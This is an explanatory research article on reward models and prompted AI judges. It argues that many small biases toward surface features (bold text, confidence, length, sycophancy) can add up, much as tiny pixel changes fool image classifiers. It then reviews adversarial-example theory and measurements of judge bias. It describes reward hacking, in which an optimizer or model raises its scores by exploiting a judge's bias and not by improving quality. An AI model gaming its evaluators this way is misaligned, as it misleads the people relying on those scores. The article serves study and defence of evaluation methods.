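# How many small biases in an AI judge can add up to one large exploitable bias

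## The argument in brief, and the terms it needs

Developers of language models rely heavily on automatic judges, which are models that score an answer or compare two answers and pick one. These judgments determine which of several drafts a user sees, which answers a model learns to produce in training, and which of two models does better in a test. A judge is biased if its judgments also depend on things other than quality, such as the number of bullet points or the confidence of the wording. Researchers have found many such biases but have mostly measured them one at a time, which leaves open what happens when many biases, each too small to cause concern, favor the same answer.

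Suppose a judge slightly favours 100 properties that have no bearing on an answer's quality, such as bold text, a confident tone and a summary at the end. Increasing any one of them by one standard deviation raises the score as much as improving the answer's quality by 0.05 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, that is about the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. No evaluator would delay a release over a bias that small. But a process that searches for high scores can increase all 100 properties at once. If each rises by one standard deviation and the bonuses add, the score rises as much as it would for a 5 standard deviation improvement in quality, even though the answer is no better.

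### Reward models and prompted judges

A reward model is a judge that returns one number for an answer and that learned to do so from preferences. Its training data consist of a prompt, an answer that a person (or another AI model) chose, and an answer that they rejected, many thousands of times over. Nobody supplies a correct score. The model has to find scores that account for the choices, and the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives it in this form:

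P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is about 0.693 for a pair with equal scores, and it falls toward zero as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a raw score of 3 means little by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression puts weight on any input that helps predict the label, whether or not anyone cares about that input.

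Structurally, a reward model is a language model with a different last step. The network reads the prompt and the answer and produces, at the final token, a list of numbers h that serves as its internal summary of the text. In a small model such as Llama-3.2-1B the list has 2,048 entries. The last step multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·h + b

Lambert describes this small linear head as the most common design. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, uses one on a 72-billion-parameter model. One exception is the reward model in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning methods, which passes h through a layer of 512 nonlinear units before computing the score.

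Because the head is linear, an edit that changes the summary h by Δh changes the score by w·Δh, so two shifts in h that would each raise the score by 0.05 together raise it by exactly 0.10. But the head does not guarantee that two edits to the *text* shift h by the sum of their separate shifts. A deep nonlinear network computes h from the text, and bold text may well affect h differently in an answer that already has headings. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether biases add.

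A prompted judge is an ordinary language model instructed to grade. The prompt typically contains grading instructions, the user's question and two answers, and the model writes a short explanation followed by a verdict (first answer, second answer or tie). A well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench includes instructions to ignore the answers' length and order. A prompted judge has no score head, so a bias shows up as a change in the grades it writes or in how often it picks an answer. Many developers use prompted judges in place of reward models to produce preference data, and a reward model trained on that data can learn their biases.

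### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

An optimizer is any process that pushes answers toward higher scores. The simplest in common use is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to one prompt, the judge scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. Lambert notes that this does not change the model that writes the answers. If developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, and whatever the judge favoured starts to become part of the model's style.

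Pressure on the judge grows as N, the number of drafts it chooses from, increases. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that simply raising N can make the selected answers worse. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises because of the judge's errors and not because the answers are better. Still, best-of-N can only choose among drafts the model happens to write, and a single draft is very unlikely to have 100 favoured properties at once.

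Reinforcement learning needs no such luck, because it changes the model. The model writes answers, the judge scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely next time. Every favoured habit can grow a little in each round. Without a brake the process can end in repeated text or nonsense that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

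training reward = r(answer) − λ · KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the current model has drifted from the starting model. To estimate it, developers take answers that the current model writes and average the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the current model than under the starting model. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the current model often writes things that the starting model would almost never have written. The number λ sets how heavily drift is penalized. The penalty applies to unusual text, whatever makes it unusual, so a drift toward better reasoning is penalized as much as an equally large drift toward more bold text.

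Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still included this penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, but it is disappearing elsewhere. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists recent recipes for training agents that leave it out, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. Agent training often takes its reward from a program that verifies the result, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimization than reward models.

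In a small experiment reported in *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen3-4B against an ordinary biased judge, an unmodified 7-billion-parameter reward model. The average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, and the rating for unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74, while rated quality barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 on a ten-point scale. The effect was milder with a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, whose answers grew from 301 to 318 words while rated quality rose from 3.85 to 4.02. The quality ratings came from Claude Sonnet 5, which is itself a prompted judge, so even these small gains are open to some doubt.

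### Surface features, sensitivities and directions

A *surface feature* is a measurable property of an answer that can change while the answer's quality stays the same. Liu and colleagues worked with seven: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and emoji. The automated search in *UNMASK* (2026) tested 95 candidate features on one of the six parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference data, and found none that reliably separated chosen answers from rejected ones. Having many features to measure therefore doesn't mean there are as many biases. On other parts, the search did find usable cues, mostly length thresholds, numbers of list items and counts of formatting marks.

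In practice, it can be hard to change one feature of an answer "while quality stays the same." Making an answer longer without making it better or worse is fiddly but possible. Making it vaguer without making it worse is much harder, yet published lists of biases include vagueness alongside length and list formatting.

*Sensitivity* is the change in the judge's score when one surface feature changes by one standard deviation and quality stays the same. The judge with 100 small biases has 100 sensitivities of 0.05, on a scale where one standard deviation of real quality counts as 1. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compute a closely related quantity while a reward model is training. They rewrite the chosen answer to neutralise its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases, and record the change in the gap between its score and the rejected answer's. Because the rejected answer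 is not rewritten, this equals the change in the chosen answer's score. They then take the absolute value, which does no harm when the aim is to flag unreliable training pairs.

Exploiting a judge's bias requires knowing its sign, which differs from judge to judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five prompted judges. Three favoured padded answers, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude leaned the other way at −0.12 and GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04. The sign also varies among reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that an older model rewarded wordy solutions to school mathematics problems, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had over-corrected.

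A *direction* is a particular combination of changes to many features, each with its own sign and size: one standard deviation more bold text, say, half a standard deviation less hedging, and no change in length. Write s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for the sensitivities and d₁, d₂, …, dₙ for the changes. If the effects add, then

change in score ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

The sum is large when every change has the same sign as the matching sensitivity. When the signs are unrelated, gains and losses mostly cancel. Answers that nobody has optimized are closer to this second case, so a judge can rank them quite well and still have a direction along which its score diverges widely from quality.

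### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument comes from work on image classifiers, where it explained how changes too faint to see can add up to a wrong label. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) later pointed out that a learned reward over many dimensions may be open to hacking if it takes pathologically high values along even one of them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) named adversarial inputs as a possible cause, but noted that an agent would have to bring about such inputs in its environment and could not just make them up. That restriction matters little for a language model, because the judge reads the text the model writes. Unlike the concern in the 2016 paper, the argument from small biases does not require any single feature to be pathological.

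In full, it runs as follows.

1. Over the relevant range, the judge's responses to separate features roughly add.
2. The judge has many small sensitivities.
3. An optimizer can move many features at once, each in the favoured direction, at little cost.
4. Bias checks look at one feature at a time.

Therefore a judge can pass every check and still be strongly exploitable.

Premise 1 could fail in either direction. Ten markers of confidence may raise the score hardly more than three do, or two cues together may have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Fein and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They estimated how a bias shifts h, removed that component, and checked whether the bias shrank. This worked for length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, but not well for sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models, so the simple picture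 probably fits some features much better than others. *Whether biases add when cues are combined in real judges* covers the direct tests.

*Why trained judges respond to many weak cues* covers premise 2. The biases that researchers report tend to be large, as expected, since large ones are easier to find and publish. For example, in Fein and colleagues' tests, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. We need separate evidence to tell whether judges also respond to many weaker cues.

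The difficulty with premise 3 is that features can conflict or overlap. An answer cannot be both terse and padded, and length and verbosity measure nearly the same thing, so 100 listed features may provide far fewer independent ways of raising the score. *How fast small sensitivities add up* works out how much this matters and how large the drift penalty is, and *What direct searches against reward models have found* covers what optimizers achieve in practice. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write poor answers that score highly, and they report success rates above 80% against leading reward models. This result supports the conclusion more than the premises, because a judge with a single large flaw would fail in the same way.

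On premise 4, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) say in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that earlier studies mostly documented biases in isolation. Their own procedure also varies one feature at a time, because changing several together would make it impossible to tell which of them caused the difference in scores. For instance, a language model rewrites an answer to have more jargon while keeping the rest the same, and the judge then scores both versions. The section *What a one-feature-at-a-time bias check can and cannot show* examines how much such a procedure misses.

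Many current judges would fail checks for individual biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the judges in their study picked the list-formatted version of an answer 89.5% of the time. An optimizer can exploit a bias that large without combining it with many small ones. The argument matters more for later judges, after developers have found the large biases, trained them down one by one, and confirmed that the judge passes the check for every feature on their list.

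## Why many tiny changes can fool a linear model

The argument comes from work on image classifiers that began in 2013, when researchers reported that they could make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for anyone to see. The first guesses were that the cause was extreme non-linearity, and that deep networks perhaps draw such contorted boundaries between classes that a wrong answer lies next to almost every right one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed nearly the opposite, that a weighted sum is enough to explain the effect.

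### The derivation

Take a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, so that its score is w·x. An attacker adds a small change η (eta) to the inputs, and the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The score therefore changes by w·η, regardless of x. Suppose the attacker can change each input by at most ε. Such a cap makes sense for images because an ordinary 8-bit file stores each pixel at one of 256 levels and discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. So a classifier should treat two images alike if no pixel differs by more than that.

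To find the most damaging η, write w·η out as w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. The attacker can choose each term separately. Where the weight is positive, the best change is +ε, and where it is negative, the best change is −ε. In short, η = ε·sign(w). Every input then adds ε times the absolute value of its weight, and the total gain is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average absolute weight. The cap ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the gain grows with n.

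Suppose a linear model has four inputs with weights of 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, and each input can change by at most 0.01. The changes that raise the score most are +0.01, −0.01, +0.01 and −0.01. Together they add only 0.004 + 0.002 + 0.001 + 0.003 = 0.01. With 10,000 inputs and the same average absolute weight of 0.25, the score rises by 25, even though each input still changes by only 0.01.

Random changes of the same size move the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01, each term of the sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the terms mostly cancel. The expected change in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which is 0.25 in the example if all 10,000 weights have the same size. Deliberately chosen changes move the score by 100 times that amount, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs.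 A tester who tried only random noise would conclude that the model was very stable.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular input a weighted sum can approximate it. The gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input changes, then takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the training cost J, a number that is larger the worse the model does on the correct label y:

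η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. This is the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once, keeps only the signs, and moves every input by ε. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other change within the cap increases the loss more. For a deep network, the method should work only as far as the linear approximation holds, so how well it works also tests the linear explanation.

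Many of the experiments used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s made errors on 1.6% of ordinary test images and on 99% of images altered with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. A change that large is easy to see, but the paper justified it on the grounds that MNIST pixels amount to ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits easily. The test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was closer to the invisible attacks that had caused the surprise. A change with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, changed how the deep network GoogLeNet classified a photograph.

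Other models did little better. At ε = 0.25, a maxout network, which is a deep network with piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. Averaging the outputs of twelve such networks still gave an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve together.

Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers altered images to fool the maxout network. When that network and a shallow linear classifier both misread one of these images, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near a stored pattern, agreed with the maxout network on 54.3% of the images they both misread. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that deep networks learn something close to the linear classifier that fits the same data, though they did not claim that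 this explains every shared mistake.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary logistic regression minimizes the average of ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where the label y is +1 or −1 and ζ(z) = log(1 + e^z). This is the loss that reward models use, with y(w·x + b) in place of the difference between two scores. An attacker who follows the recipe above lowers y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. To train against that attacker, one minimizes the average of

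ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The formula as printed in 2014 also multiplies the term ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only when y = +1. The new term penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, not the largest weight, so a thousand weights of 0.01 add the same penalty as a single weight of 10. L1 weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, adds a similar sum to the training loss, but its penalty doesn't fade once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide enough margin, as this one does. Weight decay worked poorly for the maxout network, which had more than 5% error on its own training data even with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer.

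Deep networks have no such exact formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues trained theirs with equal weight on clean and altered images, generating new alterations as the network changed. The error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise instead, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. This is expected because random changes tend to cancel out, so most noisy images are hardly any harder than clean ones and the network learns little from them.

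Some altered images still fooled the network trained with this defence, and its average confidence on them was 81.4%. Later researchers found that networks trained this way remain open to attacks that take several gradient steps, and that training on multi-step attacks works better (recounted in Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021, *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*).

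### Is summation enough to make a linear model exploitable?

The 2014 paper claims that adding up many small changes is enough to create the weakness in a linear model, and that deep networks have the weakness for this reason. The two claims need separate evidence, and Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute both in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

They dispute the claim about linear models, pointing out that a gain of 25 means little unless we know how large scores usually are. More inputs also make the ordinary score w·x larger, and if the gain and the score both grow in proportion to n, their ratio stays the same. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 51, and trained a linear classifier on each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took an average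 change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so having more inputs had not made the problem worse.

The objection is sound for those images, but it depends on how the ordinary score grows. If most inputs push the score the same way, w·x does grow in proportion to n. If their contributions have mixed signs, they partly cancel, and w·x grows only like √n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) adds a correction for how developers set up networks. Developers start with weights of typical size 1/√n, so that signals keep a steady strength from layer to layer. The chosen change then moves the score by about ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n, while the ordinary score stays roughly constant. On this account, the effect still grows with n, but more slowly than the 2014 paper predicted. With 10,000 independent inputs of standard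 deviation 1 and weights of 0.01, ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a chosen change of 0.01 per input moves the score by 1.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged small photographs from 32 to up to 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels. After ordinary training, the networks' gradients grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose with them. With strong enough adversarial training, the dependence on image size disappeared. This probably helps explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no effect of image size, since their classifiers were fairly strongly regularised, meaning that training kept the weights small.

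Their other objection to the claim about linear models is an example in which a linear classifier with thousands of inputs has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and to weigh every pixel on the right about equally. Its many small weights add up, but an attacker who changes the pixels according to those weights turns the right half from black to grey to white, so the changed image belongs to the other class and is not an adversarial example.

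A linear model with many weights is exploitable only if an attacker can raise the score without changing what the score is supposed to measure. If a judge's hundred small preferences were all for things that make answers better, an optimizer that targeted all of them would produce better answers.

### Does summation explain the weakness of deep networks?

Tanay and Griffin also compared the perturbations. The change that fools a linear classifier on MNIST is visible and looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the change that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like noise. They propose a different explanation for the second kind. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary between two classes has to cut this sheet in the right place, but the data hardly constrain the angle of the cut. If the boundary tilts until it lies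 almost flat against the sheet, it classifies real images as before, but a tiny step off the sheet crosses it.

This explanation is called boundary tilting. In one worked example, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. In experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, weak regularisation produced this kind of tilt, along with perturbations that looked like noise. It was only a hypothesis that the same thing happens in deep networks.

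Boundary tilting gives a different explanation for the weights, but in a linear model the perturbation still changes the output by the sum w·η. For judges, it suggests checking features that hardly vary in the preference data, since a reward model could put a large weight on such a feature without losing accuracy on its test set. *Why trained judges respond to many weak cues* covers where such weights come from.

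*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) challenges the linear explanation more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every region a straight line passes through. They then drew one line from a test image to an adversarial version made with the fast gradient sign method, and another to a randomly altered copy. The line to the adversarial version crossed many regions, whereas on the strictest reading of the linear explanation the original and adversarial images should share one. On MNIST, lines in the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as random ones.

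They grant that the strict reading is too strict, because the explanation only needs the slope to stay roughly constant from one region to the next. But when they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, the average error was above 250%. This is strong evidence that these networks are not close to linear over the whole length of the attack. It is weaker evidence about how the score changes along the line, because that depends only on the gradient's component in that direction, and the comparison uses the entire gradient.

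Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient to predict how large a perturbation would have to be to change the network's answer on each MNIST test image, then measured the size actually needed. The predicted and measured sizes agreed closely when a small change was enough to fool the network, but less closely as the required change grew. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar result when they trained networks with several different defences and attacked them with changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range. The networks' vulnerability followed the average size of the gradient almost exactly, regardless of the defence.

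These results fit together if deep networks are close to linear for small changes and much less so for larger ones. Cubuk and colleagues accept the linear approximation but reject high dimension as the reason small changes fool a network. They attribute the errors to the many images for which the network's two highest class scores are nearly equal, so that a small change swaps them. Similarly, when a judge compares two answers of similar quality, even a modest bonus for formatting can decide the verdict.

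A perfectly linear function is robust if its slope is gentle but not if it is steep, and εmn measures the total slope. Robustly trained networks can therefore be more linear than ordinary ones, even if networks fail because they are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines in input space.

### What theory and recent measurements add

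Bubeck and colleagues proved a version of the linear explanation for two-layer networks with random weights. Suppose the input is a vector of d numbers, scaled to have length √d. With high probability, the output and the length of the gradient are both about 1, and the gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √d. One step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output. Up to a constant factor, that step is 1/√d times the length of the input, or about 1% when d is 10,000. The proof covers networks of almost any width, short of exponentially wide. For one common type of unit, a single direction works for every input.

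*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the proof to fully connected networks with more layers. It also points out that rival theories based on general geometric arguments can show that adversarial examples exist nearby, but do not explain why one gradient step finds them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single step also suffices in convolutional networks, the standard design for images, if the depth is fixed and the units are smooth. The perturbation is again about 1/√d of the input's length, the same as for a linear model with random weights.

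All three proofs concern networks before training, and the evidence for trained networks comes from measurement. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 small photographs and searched for the nearest class boundary in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, so the vulnerable region around an image is broad and continuous, as the 2014 paper predicted. But the boundary was also more curved in the directions the attack found than in random ones, which agrees with the objection based on non-linearity. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it.

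In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still describe the origin of adversarial examples as mysterious, and they propose a different geometric explanation. They measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same class. A region with nearly as many dimensions as image space comes close to every image. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension. This is compatible with the linear explanation, because a linear classifier also assigns each class a full-dimensional region, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

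The evidence up to 2026 supports summation as an important cause of deep image classifiers' weakness to small perturbations, but does not show that it is the only cause.

### From pixels to text

The argument about judges relies only on the arithmetic of the linear model, with surface features in place of pixels and the judge's sensitivities to them in place of weights. It does not depend on why image classifiers fail. But someone attacking an image classifier has several advantages that an optimizer of text may lack.

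An attacker can change pixels separately and in tiny steps, but not words. Replacing "probably" with "certainly" makes a sentence more confident, but may also change its tone, length and truth. Small changes are still possible in a long answer because many features are averages or counts. If an answer has 50 sentences, removing the hedge from one of them changes the share of hedged sentences by two percentage points. The biases add up only if some sequence of edits moves many features in the favoured directions without the side effects undoing the gains.

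The attacker also needs the sign of every weight. For an image, one gradient gives all the signs. A reward model has a gradient too, but it applies to the numbers that represent the words, and changing a word's numbers slightly usually gives numbers that don't correspond to any word. An optimizer that gets only scores has to find the signs by trying different answers, and a sensitivity of 0.05 is easy to miss among the much larger differences in quality. Reinforcement learning can detect such weak signals better than best-of-N selection because it scores many thousands of answers.

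The largest gap is that text has no natural ε, the cap on how much each feature may change. For pixels, the cap came from the precision of an image file. Edits to an answer have no comparable threshold below which they stop mattering, and readers can see added headings and bold text. Even for images, Tanay and Griffin call the choice of a cap on each pixel reasonable but arbitrary, since people also notice how many pixels have changed. For judges, the natural replacement is to allow the optimizer any edits that leave the answer no better. One standard deviation per feature is then a convenient unit rather than a limit, since some features might move by three standard deviations without making the answer worse for the reader, and others could hardly move at all.

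A cap on each input also means that changing one input doesn't reduce how much the others can change. The gain is therefore proportional to n. This is a generous assumption for text, where fifty individually harmless edits may together make an answer unreadable. If the limit applies to the total change instead, as the drift penalty in reinforcement learning does, the gain grows more slowly (calculated in *How fast small sensitivities add up*).

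Finally, the judge has to stay roughly additive over the distance that the optimizer covers. The good agreement for images was found with changes too small to see, but raising a hundred features of an answer by one standard deviation each would make it look very different from the original. The image results therefore can't establish whether a judge's responses to individual features still add up over changes that large.

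## Why trained judges respond to many weak cues

If a judge gives small bonuses for many features, such as bold text, those bonuses come from training, not from anyone's decision. The mathematics of training on preferences makes them likely.

### How training produces small weights

Take a reward model that scores answers with a weighted sum of features. For each training pair, write Δᵢ for the value of feature i in the chosen answer minus its value in the rejected one. Training then minimizes the average of −log σ(w₁Δ₁ + … + wₙΔₙ). Suppose the weight wᵢ is zero and we raise it slightly. The loss changes at the rate

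−average of (1 − P) · Δᵢ

where P is the probability the model currently gives to the choice that was actually made. The factor 1 − P is large for pairs that the model predicts badly. Training therefore leaves wᵢ at zero only if this average is exactly zero, which means that the feature carries no information about the choices the other features fail to predict. Otherwise the feature gets some weight, even if the leftover correlation is tiny.

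The best weight for a single yes-or-no feature is ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is how often the chosen answer has the feature, counting only pairs in which exactly one answer has it. If q is 52%, the weight is 0.08. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted such pairs in a sample of 2,500 from Skywork, a public collection of about 77,000 preference pairs. When only one answer had list formatting, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Fitted separately, the two features would get weights of 0.64 and 0.18.

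A judge can also learn to give weight to a feature that nobody cares about. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs with a loss of the same form. In one, the feature is more common in chosen answers. In the other, called leakage, the feature tends to accompany something people do care about, so it helps predict which answer they choose. For instance, careful answers may tend to be long. A judge that measures care poorly can then improve its guesses by counting words, which wouldn't help if it could measure care perfectly. Both effects come from the source of the data, so collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't remove them.

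A judge trained on too little data also gives weight to irrelevant features by chance. In N tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √N. So if 2,500 pairs differ on some irrelevant feature, the chosen answer will typically have it about 49% or 51% of the time. Those pairs give no way to tell this accident from a real cue that is right 51% of the time, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that an ordinary classifier tends to use both.

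### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues also built a simple model of data in which a classifier has to rely on weak features to be accurate. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

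Let d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time, so it is almost useless alone. The average of all 10,000 also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The average therefore has the right sign 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

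With unlimited data, logistic regression would give the strong feature a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 and each weak feature a weight of 2η = 0.06. Each weak feature matters little alone, but together they add an average of 18 points in favour of the correct label, so the strong feature rarely decides the prediction.

If an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the correct label, the shift is 6% of a standard deviation, far too little to notice in any one feature. But the mean of each weak feature changes from 0.03y to −0.03y, and their combined contribution goes from 18 points for the correct label to 18 points against it. The average now has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time.

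A cleverer classifier can't avoid this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if any classifier is right on at least a share 1 − δ of ordinary examples, then its accuracy against an attacker who can move each feature by 2η is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy is right at most 76% of the time.

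The 19% comes from counting examples. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature is wrong and disagrees with the weak ones. A classifier that is right 99% of the time is wrong on only 1% of all examples, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. After the attack reverses the weak features, the strong feature is right and disagrees with them in 95% of examples. These look exactly like the ordinary conflicts, so the classifier still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

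The bound holds for any amount of data, and within this model the only way to avoid it is to give up accuracy. Training against the attack sets the weights on all the weak cues to zero, which leaves a classifier that is right 95% of the time with or without an attacker.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while training against an attacker gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. The absolute weights summed to 41.1 in the ordinary classifier and 13.7 in the one trained against an attacker. Because an attacker's gain is proportional to this sum, an attack of the same size moves the ordinary classifier's score three times as far.

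A judge of text probably has far fewer than 10,000 independent weak cues. With 100 of them and the same η, their average has the right sign only 62% of the time, and the strong feature decides most ordinary cases. But changes to text aren't naturally capped at 0.06. Raising all 100 cues by one standard deviation adds 100 × 0.06 = 6 points, about as much as switching the strong feature from wrong to right (5.9 points). Weak cues can therefore be worth exploiting even when they add little to a judge's accuracy. This calculation assumes independent cues, but surface features of text usually aren't independent.

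### Judges that learn from the same data

In the model, the weak correlations are in the data, so any two classifiers trained on it will learn roughly the same signs. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that an attack on one classifier should work on others, even if each learned from its own sample. This may help explain why the image classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues tested so often chose the same wrong digit. But two judges share the weights that arise by chance only if they learned from the same pairs.

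Many reward models learn from the same pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained four on Skywork, starting from three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark with short, detailed and richly formatted versions of each answer. When the better answer also had the richer style, the four models picked it 86% to 88% of the time. When the worse answer had the richer style, they picked the better one only 42% to 47% of the time, which is below chance. The four models agreed closely, but the test covered length and formatting, which are strong cues, so the result is less informative about weak ones.

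Wang and colleagues then used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to calculate how much weight each training pair should get to make the judge rely less on style. Retraining that model with these weights raised its accuracy on the hard cases by 14.2 percentage points. The same weights raised accuracy by 16.0 points for the smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for the larger one, but by only 2.8 for Llama. Llama ended up with much the same bias as Gemma, but apparently did not learn it from the same pairs in the same way.

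A trained judge also inherits preferences from the model it starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma by scoring one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Given the same preference data from the same developer, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The difference persisted when they trained more models with different sources and amounts of preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favor text from their own base model.

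A favoured direction that an optimizer has found in one judge should therefore work partly, but not fully, on another judge trained on the same data. For the same reason, averaging the scores of several such judges removes the quirks that differ between them but keeps the cues they share.

### What the preference data contain

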